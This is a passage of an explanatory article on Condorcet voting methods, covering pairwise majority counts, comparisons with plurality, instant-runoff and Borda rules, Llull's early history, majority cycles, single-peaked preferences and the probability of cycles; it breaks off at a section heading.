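# Condorcet methods: choosing a winner by head-to-head majorities

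## How head-to-head counts find a winner and a loser

A Condorcet method is a voting rule for filling a single office, such as a mayoralty or a seat in a legislature. The count compares the candidates two at a time, and the candidate preferred by more voters wins each comparison. A candidate who wins all of their comparisons wins the election. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and political philosopher who argued for the principle in 1785. The many Condorcet methods differ only in what they do when no candidate beats all the others, which can happen even if every voter has consistent preferences.

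Condorcet methods build on the unusually strong case for majority voting in elections with two candidates. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only rule for two options that gives a result for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to changes in the votes, so that one voter's change of mind breaks a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the conditions in full. No rule has an equally strong case when there are three or more candidates, so Condorcet proposed splitting the larger contest into two-candidate ones.

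### The ballot and the pairwise table

Voters normally fill in a ranked ballot, ordering the candidates from first choice to last. They can instead choose between the candidates in each pair directly, but this is uncommon. A ranking shows the voter's choice in every pair, since the voter prefers whichever candidate is ranked higher. The pairwise count for two candidates x and y consists of the number of voters who prefer x to y and the number who prefer y to x.

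Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, write the first of these numbers as p(x, y), omitting a symbol for the particular set of ballots. A candidate x is the Condorcet winner if p(x, z) > p(z, x) for every other candidate z, and the Condorcet loser if p(x, z) < p(z, x) for every other z, meaning that x loses every comparison. An election can have at most one Condorcet winner, because two would each have to beat the other, and at most one Condorcet loser for the same reason.

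An example from the law professor Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin makes this concrete. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, imagine an electorate with three candidates, Blue and Red at the two ends of the political spectrum and Purple between them. Out of every 100 voters:

| | 45 voters | 25 voters | 30 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Purple | Blue |
| Second choice | Purple | Red | Purple |
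| Third choice | Blue | Blue | Red |

To compare Purple with Red, ignore Blue and see which of the other two each group puts higher. The 25 voters in the middle column prefer Purple, and so do the 30 whose favourite is Blue, which makes 55 against 45. Purple beats Blue with the first two groups, 70 to 30. Red also beats Blue 70 to 30. The pairwise table collects all of this, each cell giving the number of voters who prefer the candidate on the left to the candidate at the top:

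| | over Red | over Purple | over Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 45 | 70 |
| Purple | 55 | – | 70 |
| Blue | 30 | 30 | – |

Purple wins both comparisons and is the Condorcet winner. Blue loses both and is the Condorcet loser.

### Three other rules on the same ballots

Purple has the fewest first choices of the three, which is enough to defeat her under plurality voting, the most common voting method. Each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, with or without a majority. Britain's House of Commons elections and most American elections use this method. If everyone names a true favourite, Red wins with 45 votes to Blue's 30 and Purple's 25.

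Red won only because Blue ran. Without Blue, his 30 supporters would vote for Purple, and she would beat Red 55 to 45, even though no voter had changed their mind about Red and Purple. Foley and Maskin appeal to the economist Kenneth Arrow's principle of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, if the serious choice is between Red and Purple, voters' opinions of a third candidate should not decide it.

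Instant-runoff voting, which American sources often call ranked-choice voting, does use the rankings, but in stages. A candidate with more than half the first choices wins at once. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated and each of those ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots still in play. The method is the one-seat version of a procedure that Carl Andrae in Denmark and Thomas Hare in England devised independently in the 1850s, and Australia uses it for its House of Representatives. On the ballots above, nobody reaches 51, so Purple is eliminated first. All 25 of her ballots rank Red second, so Red beats Blue 70 to 30. Red would have lost to Purple head-to-head, but the count never compares those two directly.

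The Borda count takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary and rival. Candidates earn points for their place on each ballot and the highest total wins. With three candidates Foley and Maskin give 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third:

- Red: 45 × 3 + 25 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 215
- Purple: 25 × 3 + 75 × 2 = 225
- Blue: 30 × 3 + 70 × 1 = 160

So the Borda count elects Purple too. Many writers award 2, 1 and 0 points instead, which lowers every total here by 100 without changing the order. The totals are then 115, 125 and 60, which are the sums of the rows in the pairwise table (45 + 70 for Red, 55 + 70 for Purple, 30 + 30 for Blue). They match because a candidate's score on this scale is one point for each time a voter prefers that candidate to a rival, which is how the political scientist Dan Felsenthal defines it in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting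 Various Voting Procedures* (2010). The Borda count and the Condorcet methods can therefore start from the same table, though the Borda count adds up each candidate's pairwise votes, while the Condorcet principle is based on who won each pairing.

Foley and Maskin appeal to majority rule to defend electing Purple, who has a quarter of the first choices. If Red won, 55 voters in 100 would prefer a particular other candidate, whereas no majority would agree on a replacement for Purple. The objection is that a pairwise count records which candidate each voter prefers but not how strongly. Red's and Blue's supporters may barely be able to stand Purple. Foley and Maskin themselves credit the Borda count with taking some account of intensity, though only through places on the ballot. The mathematicians David McCune and Jennifer Wilson go further in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular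 Candidate?* (2026). They place voters and candidates at points in space, measure a voter's dissatisfaction by the distance to the elected candidate, and note that a Condorcet winner can have the largest total distance of any candidate. Somebody who thinks elections should maximise total satisfaction therefore has a reason to reject the Condorcet principle.

### Counting in practice

With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three candidates need three comparisons, four need six, and ten need 45. These comparisons don't require separate votes. Officials or a computer go through the ballots once, adding one to the proper cell for each pair on each ballot.

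Local counts can then be combined by addition. Suppose 60 of the 100 voters live in a northern district, where Red beats Purple 35 to 25, and 40 live in a southern one, where Purple beats Red 30 to 10. Each district reports its table, and the central office adds them to find that Purple beats Red 55 to 45. Under instant-runoff voting, neither district can start transferring ballots until both have reported their first choices and officials have worked out which candidate is eliminated first. The districts could instead report how many voters chose each complete ranking, but ten candidates allow 3,628,800 rankings, while the pairwise table has only 90 numbers.

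Voters often leave some candidates unranked. The usual convention places these candidates below every ranked one and records no preference among them. *Condorcet Voting*, a guide from the Equal Vote Coalition, an American group that campaigns for new voting rules, describes a count that follows this convention and also lets voters give two candidates the same rank. A voter who does this adds nothing to either candidate's total in the comparison between them.

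Alaska's special US House election of August 2022 illustrates the convention. Two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola, and 30 percent of voters ranked only one of them. The pairwise results can be calculated from Foley and Maskin's rounded percentages for each kind of ballot. Begich beats Palin 53.5 to 33.5, with the 13 percent who ranked only Peltola counted for neither. He beats Peltola 46 to 43, and Peltola beats Palin 49 to 45. Begich is therefore the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. But Begich had the fewest first choices, so Alaska's instant-runoff count eliminated him and elected Peltola.

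Begich beats Peltola under the usual definition, even though only 46 percent of all voters prefer him to her, because it requires only that more voters prefer him than prefer her. Barberà and Bossert discuss a test based on all voters, which the economist Gabrielle Demange proposed in 1983: a candidate passes if, for each rival, fewer than half of all voters rank that rival higher. Begich passes on the Alaskan figures, but so does Peltola, since only 46 percent put Begich above her and 45 percent put Palin above her. Barberà and Bossert point out that this looser test can even admit a Condorcet loser. Demange had other uses for it, in spatial models of voting, but it admits too many candidates to be a good way of picking out a single deserving one.

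Exact ties are a smaller problem, mostly confined to committees and other small electorates, but they have caused much confusion over terms. In *Weak Condorcet winner(s) revisited*, Felsenthal and Tideman (2014) call a candidate who beats every rival a strong Condorcet winner, and one who loses to none but ties with at least one a weak Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Condorcet winner" for both. The difference matters because a rule that always elects a strong Condorcet winner may still fail to elect a weak one. Felsenthal gives Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes candidates with low Borda scores, as an example.

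Weak winners are also of limited use because a candidate can be a weak winner and a weak loser at once. If two voters each prefer a different one of two candidates, the candidates tie. Both are weak winners because neither loses, and both are weak losers because neither wins. The same happens with more candidates when half the voters hold one ranking and the other half hold its exact reverse, since every candidate ties with every other. Barberà and Bossert propose a middle category for candidates who win or tie every comparison and win at least one, which prevents anyone from being both a winner and a loser. Without a qualifier, "Condorcet winner" normally refers to a strong winner, as in the strict definition given earlier.

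### Electing the winner and never electing the loser

Two of the criteria theorists use to judge voting rules are based on the pairwise table. The Condorcet winner criterion requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and a rule that meets it is called a Condorcet method. The Condorcet loser criterion requires a rule never to elect a Condorcet loser. Felsenthal lists violations of the two criteria as separate paradoxes. Electing a Condorcet loser is also called the Borda paradox.

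It is easy to assume that a rule good enough to find the best candidate would also avoid the worst, or the other way round. Neither follows. Plurality voting fails on both counts, and a small change to the earlier example is enough to show it. Let ten of Red's supporters go over to Blue and adopt the ranking of Blue's other voters:

| | 35 voters | 25 voters | 40 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Purple | Blue |
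| Second choice | Purple | Red | Purple |
| Third choice | Blue | Blue | Red |

Purple is still the Condorcet winner, now beating Red 65 to 35 and Blue 60 to 40. Blue still loses both comparisons, and 60 voters in 100 rank him last. But he wins under plurality voting, with 40 votes to Red's 35.

Instant-runoff voting does better here, though it still does not elect Purple. She is eliminated first, her ballots pass to Red, and Red defeats Blue 60 to 40. Instant-runoff voting can never elect a Condorcet loser such as Blue. If the count continues until two candidates remain, each remaining ballot goes to whichever of them the voter ranked higher, so the last round is a head-to-head comparison, which a Condorcet loser always loses. Ballots that rank neither finalist drop out of that round, but they would add nothing to the pairwise count either. A Condorcet loser also cannot win in an earlier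 round, because a candidate with more than half the ballots still in play beats every remaining rival head-to-head, and a Condorcet loser beats nobody.

McCune and Wilson note that the guarantee can fail when candidates tie for elimination. Suppose Blue has 40 first choices while Red and Purple have 30 each, and their supporters all put Blue last. If the rules eliminate both tied candidates together, Blue is the only one left and wins without facing a final round. Eliminating only one of them, chosen by lot, restores the guarantee.

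The Borda count also meets the loser criterion. Suppose n voters rank all m candidates and a last place earns no points. The candidates' points then total nm(m − 1)/2, as Felsenthal notes, so the average is n(m − 1)/2. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of their votes in the m − 1 head-to-head comparisons. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each, so they finish below the average and another candidate must score higher. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner always scores above the average, but they may not come first. Suppose 60 voters rank Red, Purple, Blue and 40 rank Purple, Blue, Red. Red beats both rivals 60 to 40 and is the first choice of a majority. Yet Purple wins the Borda count by 140 to 120, because Purple gets a second place from each of Red's voters while Red gets nothing from Purple's.

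So instant-runoff voting and the Borda count satisfy the loser criterion but fail the winner criterion. A method can also do the reverse, because the winner criterion doesn't restrict elections without a Condorcet winner, and such an election can still have a Condorcet loser. In these elections, the Condorcet method minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. If three candidates beat each other in a circle by wide margins and a fourth loses narrowly to all three, minimax elects the fourth, who is the Condorcet loser.

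Avoiding the Condorcet loser is in any case a modest safeguard, because many elections have no such candidate and there are other ways to be unpopular. McCune and Wilson give an example with 19 voters:

| | 6 voters | 8 voters | 4 voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | A | B | A |

In the instant runoff, C is eliminated with five first choices. Four of those ballots pass to A and one to B, so A wins 10 to 9. But A has the lowest Borda score, with 16 points against 23 for B and 18 for C, and nine of the 19 voters rank A last. A avoids being the Condorcet loser only because it beats B by one vote.

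### The early history of the idea

Centuries before Condorcet, the Majorcan philosopher and missionary Ramon Llull described elections that compare every candidate with every other, for choosing abbots, bishops and other church officers. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, published his three surviving texts on the subject with translations. The last dates from 1299, the year often given for Llull's invention. The earliest, which they place before 1283, has the fullest instructions. In its example, 16 people are both voters and candidates, which makes 120 pairs. For each pair, the two leave the hall, the others declare on oath which of them is worthier, and the winner gets a dot beside their letter in a table. If the vote is tied, both get a dot. Whoever has the most dots is elected. A tie for first place is settled by a further vote or, if that fails,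 by drawing lots.

A Condorcet winner gets a dot in all her comparisons and nobody else can, so this method is a Condorcet method in the modern sense. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, considers it more effective at producing a winner than Condorcet's own system. This is because one candidate usually has the most victories even when nobody has won every comparison.

The procedure was slow, however. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that 120 comparisons would have taken between 10 and 20 hours. In Llull's novel *Blaquerna*, of about 1283, a convent of 20 nuns first chooses seven electors, who then compare nine candidates in 36 pairs. The method in the text of 1 July 1299 needs even fewer comparisons. The loser of each vote is eliminated and the winner faces the next candidate, so nine candidates need only eight votes. A Condorcet winner still wins, whenever she enters. If there is none, the order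 of entry can decide the result, and Hägele and Pukelsheim find that it favours candidates who enter late.

Llull believed that a complete series of comparisons would reveal God's truth about the worthiest candidate, rather than just a fair summary of opinion. No one knows whether any religious house ever used his rules, and his texts had little chance to influence later writers. For a long time, scholars knew only the *Blaquerna* chapter. The 1299 text resurfaced in 1937, in a copy probably made by the fifteenth-century churchman Nicholas of Cusa, who later proposed a variant of the Borda count. The earliest text resurfaced in the Vatican Library in 1959.

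The modern study of voting began in Paris, where Borda presented his points system to the Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770. In 1785 Condorcet published his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*, which argued for pairwise majority voting and for electing what he called the majority candidate. The essay also showed that there may be no such candidate. It is hard to tell what Condorcet wanted done in that case, and later readers have offered their own reconstructions. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, independently arrived at some of the same ideas in the 1870s.

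According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern researchers learned of Borda, Condorcet and Dodgson largely through the Scottish economist Duncan Black in the mid-twentieth century. In the same period, Arrow moved from studying particular rules to studying all possible ones. He proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet five conditions that each look reasonable, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Borda's method violates that condition because its ranking of two candidates can depend on where voters place a third. Pairwise majority voting satisfies the condition, but the resulting majorities may not form a ranking.

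## Why there may be no Condorcet winner

Three voters and three candidates are enough to leave an election without a Condorcet winner:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

Each voter's preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers one candidate to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 put B above C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. But voters 2 and 3 put C above A, so C beats A by 2 to 1, whereas a single voter who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. This is called a majority cycle, and it means that whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate.

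This can happen because each comparison has a different majority. Only voter 1 prefers both A to B and B to C, so only voter 1 must prefer A to C to be consistent. The other two voters can prefer C to A, and both do, so they outvote voter 1.

Condorcet's own example had 60 voters. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, reproduce it:

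| | 23 voters | 2 voters | 17 voters | 10 voters | 8 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | A | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | C | A | B | A |

A beats B 33 to 27, B beats C 42 to 18, and C beats A 35 to 25.

Majorities in a cycle can be large. Foley and Maskin give an example in which 35 percent of voters rank the candidates x, y, z, 34 percent rank them y, z, x and 31 percent rank them z, x, y. Thus 66 percent prefer x to y, 69 percent prefer y to z and 65 percent prefer z to x. A consistent voter can hold at most two of these three preferences, so the three majorities add up to at most 200 percent and the smallest cannot exceed two-thirds.

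Cancelling opposite rankings gives a simple test for a cycle among three candidates. A voter who ranks them A, B, C and one who ranks them C, B, A cancel out in every comparison, so removing both changes no margin. Doing this for every pair of opposite rankings in Condorcet's example leaves 15 voters with A, B, C, 17 with B, C, A and 8 with C, A, B. Elsholtz and List (2005) prove in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* that a cycle exists exactly when the remaining voters hold all three of these rankings, or all three of their reverses, and each group is smaller than the other two combined. In Condorcet's example, the largest group has 17 voters and the other two have 23 combined, so there is a cycle. If the largest group had 24, B would be the first choice of most of the remaining voters and would beat both rivals.

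### Elections with a winner but no loser, and the Smith set

With three candidates and no ties, an election has either both a Condorcet winner and a Condorcet loser or neither. The three head-to-head comparisons can come out in eight ways. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, notes that six of these put the candidates in order and two are cycles. When the candidates are in order, the top one beats both others and the bottom one loses to both. In a cycle, every candidate wins one comparison and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner or loser.

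With four candidates, an election can have a Condorcet winner without a Condorcet loser, or a loser without a winner. If the three voters from the start of this section all rank a new candidate, D, first, then D is the Condorcet winner, but there is no Condorcet loser because A, B and C each still beat one of the others. If they all rank D last, D is the Condorcet loser and there is no Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, found a winner without a loser in survey data on a Finnish election.

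Larger elections can produce any pattern of results at all. According to a theorem by Bernard Debord that Harrison-Trainor cites, one can write down any set of head-to-head victories and margins, and some collection of consistent voters will produce it exactly. The only restriction is that the margins must be all odd or all even. (With an odd number of voters and full rankings, every margin is odd.)

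Even when there is no Condorcet winner, there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. At least one group qualifies, because the group of all candidates has nobody outside it. To see why only one can be smallest, suppose two groups qualified and neither contained the other. Some candidate x would be only in the first group and some candidate y only in the second, so x and y would have to beat each other, which is impossible. Of any two qualifying groups, one must therefore contain the other, so there is only one smallest group.

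If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. It contains A, B and C in the example with D at the bottom, and only D in the example with D at the top. Without ties it never has exactly two members, because one of them would beat the other and everyone else, and so would be the Condorcet winner. Even when the leading candidates form a majority cycle, voters can still clearly reject the rest. But if only three candidates run and they form a cycle, the Smith set contains all three, so it rules no one out.

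### Preferences that rule out cycles

The voters in the opening example have no common picture of how the candidates relate to one another. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot occur if the candidates can be placed along a line, say from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they lie, on either side, from that voter's favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The voters need to agree only on the order of the candidates along the line, and their favourites can be anywhere on it.

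Foley and Maskin give the proof in a few lines. Suppose the number of voters is odd and they are arranged by the position of their favourite candidate. The median voter has equally many voters on either side. Let M be the median voter's favourite, and let R be any candidate to the right of M. A voter whose favourite is M, or lies to the left of M, has to pass M on the way to R, and so prefers M to R. These voters include the median voter and everyone to the median voter's left, who together make up more than half the electorate, so M beats R. By the same argument in the other direction, M beats every candidate on the left, and is therefore the Condorcet winner.

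This explains why Purple won every comparison in the earlier example despite having the fewest first choices. The candidates from left to right are Blue, Purple and Red, with 30, 25 and 45 first choices, so the median voter is a Purple supporter. A candidate in the middle of the line does not always win, however. If 60 of the 100 voters ranked Red first, the median voter would be one of them and Red would be the Condorcet winner.

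Black's condition also yields a complete order of the candidates. Without M, the rankings of the remaining candidates are still single-peaked, so one of them beats all the others. Repeating this step ranks every candidate down to the last, who is the Condorcet loser. With an even number of voters, the two in the middle may have different favourites, who then tie with each other and lose to no one.

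No large electorate meets Black's condition perfectly. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, the obvious order of the candidates was Peltola, Begich, Palin. Foley and Maskin report that 2 percent of voters ranked Palin first and Peltola second, and 2.5 percent ranked Peltola first and Palin second. There was still a Condorcet winner, Begich, which is possible because Black's condition is sufficient but not necessary for one to exist.

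The economist Amartya Sen found a weaker sufficient condition in 1966, known as value restriction. A set of three candidates meets it if, among those three, there is one whom no voter ranks first, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. If every set of three candidates meets the condition and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces no cycles.

Single-peaked preferences qualify, because nobody ranks the middle one of three candidates last. Elsholtz and List match the other two possibilities with patterns that earlier theorists had identified. For example, when residents along a road disagree about where on it to put a rubbish dump, each wants the dump far away, so each prefers a site at one end or the other and nobody ranks the middle site first. Nobody ranks a candidate second when that candidate divides the electorate so sharply that each voter puts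 them either above both rivals or below both.

Elsholtz and List prove Sen's theorem with elementary algebra. Write ABC for the number of voters with that ranking, and so on for the other five. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the victories of A over B and of B over C mean that

- ABC + ACB + CAB > BAC + BCA + CBA
- ABC + BAC + BCA > ACB + CAB + CBA

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves ABC > CBA. The other two pairs of victories likewise give BCA > ACB and CAB > BAC. So at least one voter must hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Together, these rankings put every candidate in every position once. If there is a candidate whom no voter ranks in a particular position, one of the three rankings is missing and the cycle cannot occur. The same reasoning rules out the cycle in the opposite direction.

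Longer cycles need no separate treatment because, without ties, three of the candidates in any longer cycle also form a cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

If we know only which rankings occur, and not how many voters hold each, we can infer little more than Sen's value restriction already tells us. If ABC, BCA and CAB all occur, for example, there would be a cycle if large and equal numbers of voters held each. Elsholtz and List therefore doubt that value restriction has an attractive generalisation of the same simple kind.

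### What changes with a second dimension

A single line can represent voters' positions when they divide over one issue. If they care about two, such as taxes and immigration, each voter has an ideal position in a plane and prefers whichever candidate is closer to it.

Place three voters at the corners of a triangle whose sides are all 10 units long. Candidate A stands on the side from voter 1 to voter 3, 3 units from voter 1. Candidate B stands on the side from voter 2 to voter 1, 3 units from voter 2. Candidate C stands on the side from voter 3 to voter 2, 3 units from voter 3. The distances are:

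| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 7 | 8.9 |
| Voter 2 | 8.9 | 3 | 7 |
| Voter 3 | 7 | 8.9 | 3 |

Voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. These are the same rankings as in the opening example, though these voters all agree about where every candidate stands. Agreeing on the candidates' positions in a plane does not have the same effect as agreeing on their positions along a line, because in a plane there may be no position that lies between all the others.

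If candidates could stand anywhere in this plane, every position would lose to some other position. If a point is not on the side joining voters 1 and 2, moving it straight towards that side brings it closer to both of them, so they prefer the new point and outvote voter 3. A point already on that side cannot also lie on both of the other sides, so it loses in the same way to a point reached by moving straight towards a side it is not on.

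In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a position in several dimensions can withstand every challenge. It requires a demanding kind of symmetry, which *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates for an electorate spread continuously over the space. Each voter has a direction in which they would most like to move from the position. For every cone of directions, exactly as many voters must want to move that way as the opposite way.

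An example with five voters shows how fragile the balance is. One voter's ideal position is at the centre, and the others' are one unit away to the north, south, east and west. Any move from the centre is worse for the central voter and better for at most two of the others, so the centre beats every alternative. But if the northern voter's ideal position shifts slightly to the east, a very small step east, angled a little to the south, brings the policy closer to the northern, southern and eastern voters, so three of the five now prefer it to the centre.

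Conditions such as value restriction don't help here either. In *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, Kramer (1973) showed that even very modest differences in tastes violate them when voters choose from a whole space of policies. He judged that for most purposes they are probably almost as restrictive as requiring unanimity.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that majority cycles generally extend across almost the whole space rather than staying within a small central region. Between almost any two points runs a chain of proposals, each of which defeats the one before it by majority vote. The Smith set then includes virtually the entire space and is useless for choosing a policy. Somebody who controls the order of votes could lead a committee almost anywhere, including to a policy that every member likes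 less than some available alternative. The assumptions are weak. Voters' preferences must vary continuously from point to point, and no two voters can have the same preferences, even locally.

Some political scientists concluded that majority decisions have no stable basis in what voters want. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) describe how the slogan "anything can happen" led some of their colleagues to doubt that a science of politics was possible.

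Plott's and McKelvey's theorems, however, concern a choice among infinitely many positions, whereas an election offers a short list of candidates. One of them may well beat all the others on the list, even though some hypothetical rival would have beaten that candidate. McKelvey proved that a path to almost any point exists, but did not prove that a committee will take it. To lead a committee along it, somebody would have to know the members' preferences, put forward the right proposals in the right order and rely on the members to vote at each step without looking ahead. Later geometrical work found that such steering becomes harder as the voters' positions become more nearly symmetrical, and that it is much easier to move a committee towards the centre than away from it. The theorems also contain no probabilities, so the frequency of cycles among a handful of candidates has to be worked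 out separately.

### How often cycles occur in simple probability models

Theorists have most often calculated this frequency using the impartial culture model, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three candidates, there are six possible rankings, so each voter has a one-in-six chance of picking any given one.

Three voters can rank candidates A, B and C in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle occurs only when the voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. Each set can be assigned to the three voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 possibilities are cyclic, or 5.6 percent. Embar and Zeilberger extend the count to larger electorates in *Counting Condorcet*. With five voters, 540 of the 7,776 possibilities are cyclic, or 6.9 percent, and with 199 voters, 8.7 percent are.

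The probability levels off at a value that the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud found in 1952. One way to derive it begins with a single voter and candidate A. If A comes first on the ballot, the voter puts A above both B and C. If A comes last, the voter puts A below both. Only when A is in the middle do the two comparisons go different ways. They agree with probability 2/3 and differ with probability 1/3, so the correlation between them is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a very large electorate, A's margins over B and over C follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions) with the same correlation. For two such quantities, each as likely to be positive as negative, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + (1/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 30.4 percent. That is A's chance of being the Condorcet winner. B and C have the same chance, and no two candidates can both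 be Condorcet winners, so

probability of a Condorcet winner = 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.9123

This leaves 8.8 percent of elections without a Condorcet winner. Harrison-Trainor points out that the figure is lower than one might expect. Two of the eight possible combinations of head-to-head results are cycles, so if all eight were equally likely, a quarter of elections would have no winner. Cycles are rarer than that because each voter ranks the candidates, which makes a candidate who beats one rival more likely to beat the other.

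More candidates make a winner much less likely. The following percentages of elections without a Condorcet winner come from figures that Harrison-Trainor collects:

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 5.6 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 27.1 |
| Voters without limit | 8.8 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 41.5 |

With ten candidates and a very large electorate the figure is 48.9 percent, and it approaches 100 as candidates are added without end. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, recall a formula from 1971 for any number of candidates m. Multiplying their expression for one candidate by m gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists:

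(m/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) (1 − Φ(u))^(m−1) du

The integral runs over all values of u, and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The formula is very accurate even for modest odd numbers of voters. With an even number of voters, candidates can tie, so a winner is less likely than the formula implies, but the difference approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

A second common model, impartial anonymous culture, treats every possible tally as equally likely, where a tally records how many voters chose each ranking but not who they were. Three voters and three candidates allow 56 tallies, of which two, or 3.6 percent, are cyclic. The probability that all three voters choose ABC is 1 in 56 under this model but 1 in 216 under impartial culture, so the anonymous model gives much more weight to electorates that lean one way.

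For an odd number of voters v, Gehrlein and Lepelley give the probability of a cycle as

(v − 1)(v + 7) / (16(v + 2)(v + 4))

As v increases, the numerator and the bracketed terms in the denominator grow at the same rate, so the probability approaches 1/16, or 6.25 percent. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives the same limit by computing a volume in the space of possible tallies.

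Gehrlein and Lepelley attribute the lower figure to a degree of dependence among the voters. Both models can be described using an urn that starts with six balls, one for each ranking. Under impartial culture, each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking and puts it back. Under impartial anonymous culture, each voter also adds another ball of the same kind, which makes later voters more likely to agree with earlier ones. Even this mild tendency to agree cuts the frequency of cycles by more than a quarter.

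### Why these figures are benchmarks

Real voters don't choose their rankings at random. Gehrlein and Lepelley accept this and say that nobody ever meant the models to be realistic. They argue that models with no favoured candidate make every head-to-head contest close, which is when cycles occur most easily. If a paradox is uncommon even under those conditions, it should be rarer still in practice. They read the 8.8 percent as an upper bound for models with no built-in tendency towards either a winner or a cycle.

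McCune and Wilson call impartial culture a "worst-case" environment, which is fair for models that treat the candidates evenly, but other distributions can make a Condorcet winner even less likely. If every voter chose at random among only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, a cycle would become almost certain as the electorate grew. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) corrects earlier suggestions that no distribution makes a winner less likely than impartial culture does, and calculates the true minimum for every number of voters and candidates.

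The exact percentages also depend on perfect balance. As the number of independent voters grows, the share holding each ranking settles close to its underlying probability. If those probabilities favour A over B, B over C and A over C, the majorities will almost surely do the same, and the chance of a cycle falls towards zero. If they favour A over B, B over C and C over A, the chance of a cycle rises towards one. Luck still matters with millions of voters only when the contests are evenly balanced. When Embar and Zeilberger give one ranking probability 3/8 and the other five 1/8 each, the chance of a cycle is 1.7 percent with 59 voters and 0.9 percent with 79, and it keeps falling as voters are added.

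Other models assume a common tendency among voters. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings vary around a reference ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−ρd), where d is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn the reference into that ranking, and ρ measures how closely voters follow the reference. If ρ is 0, all rankings are equally likely, as in impartial culture. Caizergues and colleagues note that for any positive ρ, however small, the probability that the reference ranking's top candidate is the Condorcet winner approaches one as the electorate grows. They also calculated how quickly the bottom candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner disappears. With three candidates and each swap halving a ranking's probability, the bottom candidate was never the Condorcet winner in 10,000 simulated elections with 30 or more voters.

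Instead of assuming a shared ranking, spatial models place voters and candidates in a common space and assume that voters prefer nearer candidates. If all the positions lie on one line, Black's theorem applies and the probability of a cycle is zero for an odd number of voters. In two dimensions cycles are possible but usually rare, because many voters scattered around a common centre come close to the symmetry that Plott described. In simulations with 201 voters and five candidates, in two or four dimensions, at most 2 percent of elections had no Condorcet winner, compared with about a quarter under impartial culture with a similar number of voters.

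How often cycles occur therefore depends on how far voters' preferences share a common structure, which has to be established from evidence, not mathematics alone. Barbaro and Kurella found one cycle in surveys of 253 national elections, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to match how people had voted.

### Whether cycles make the will of the majority meaningless

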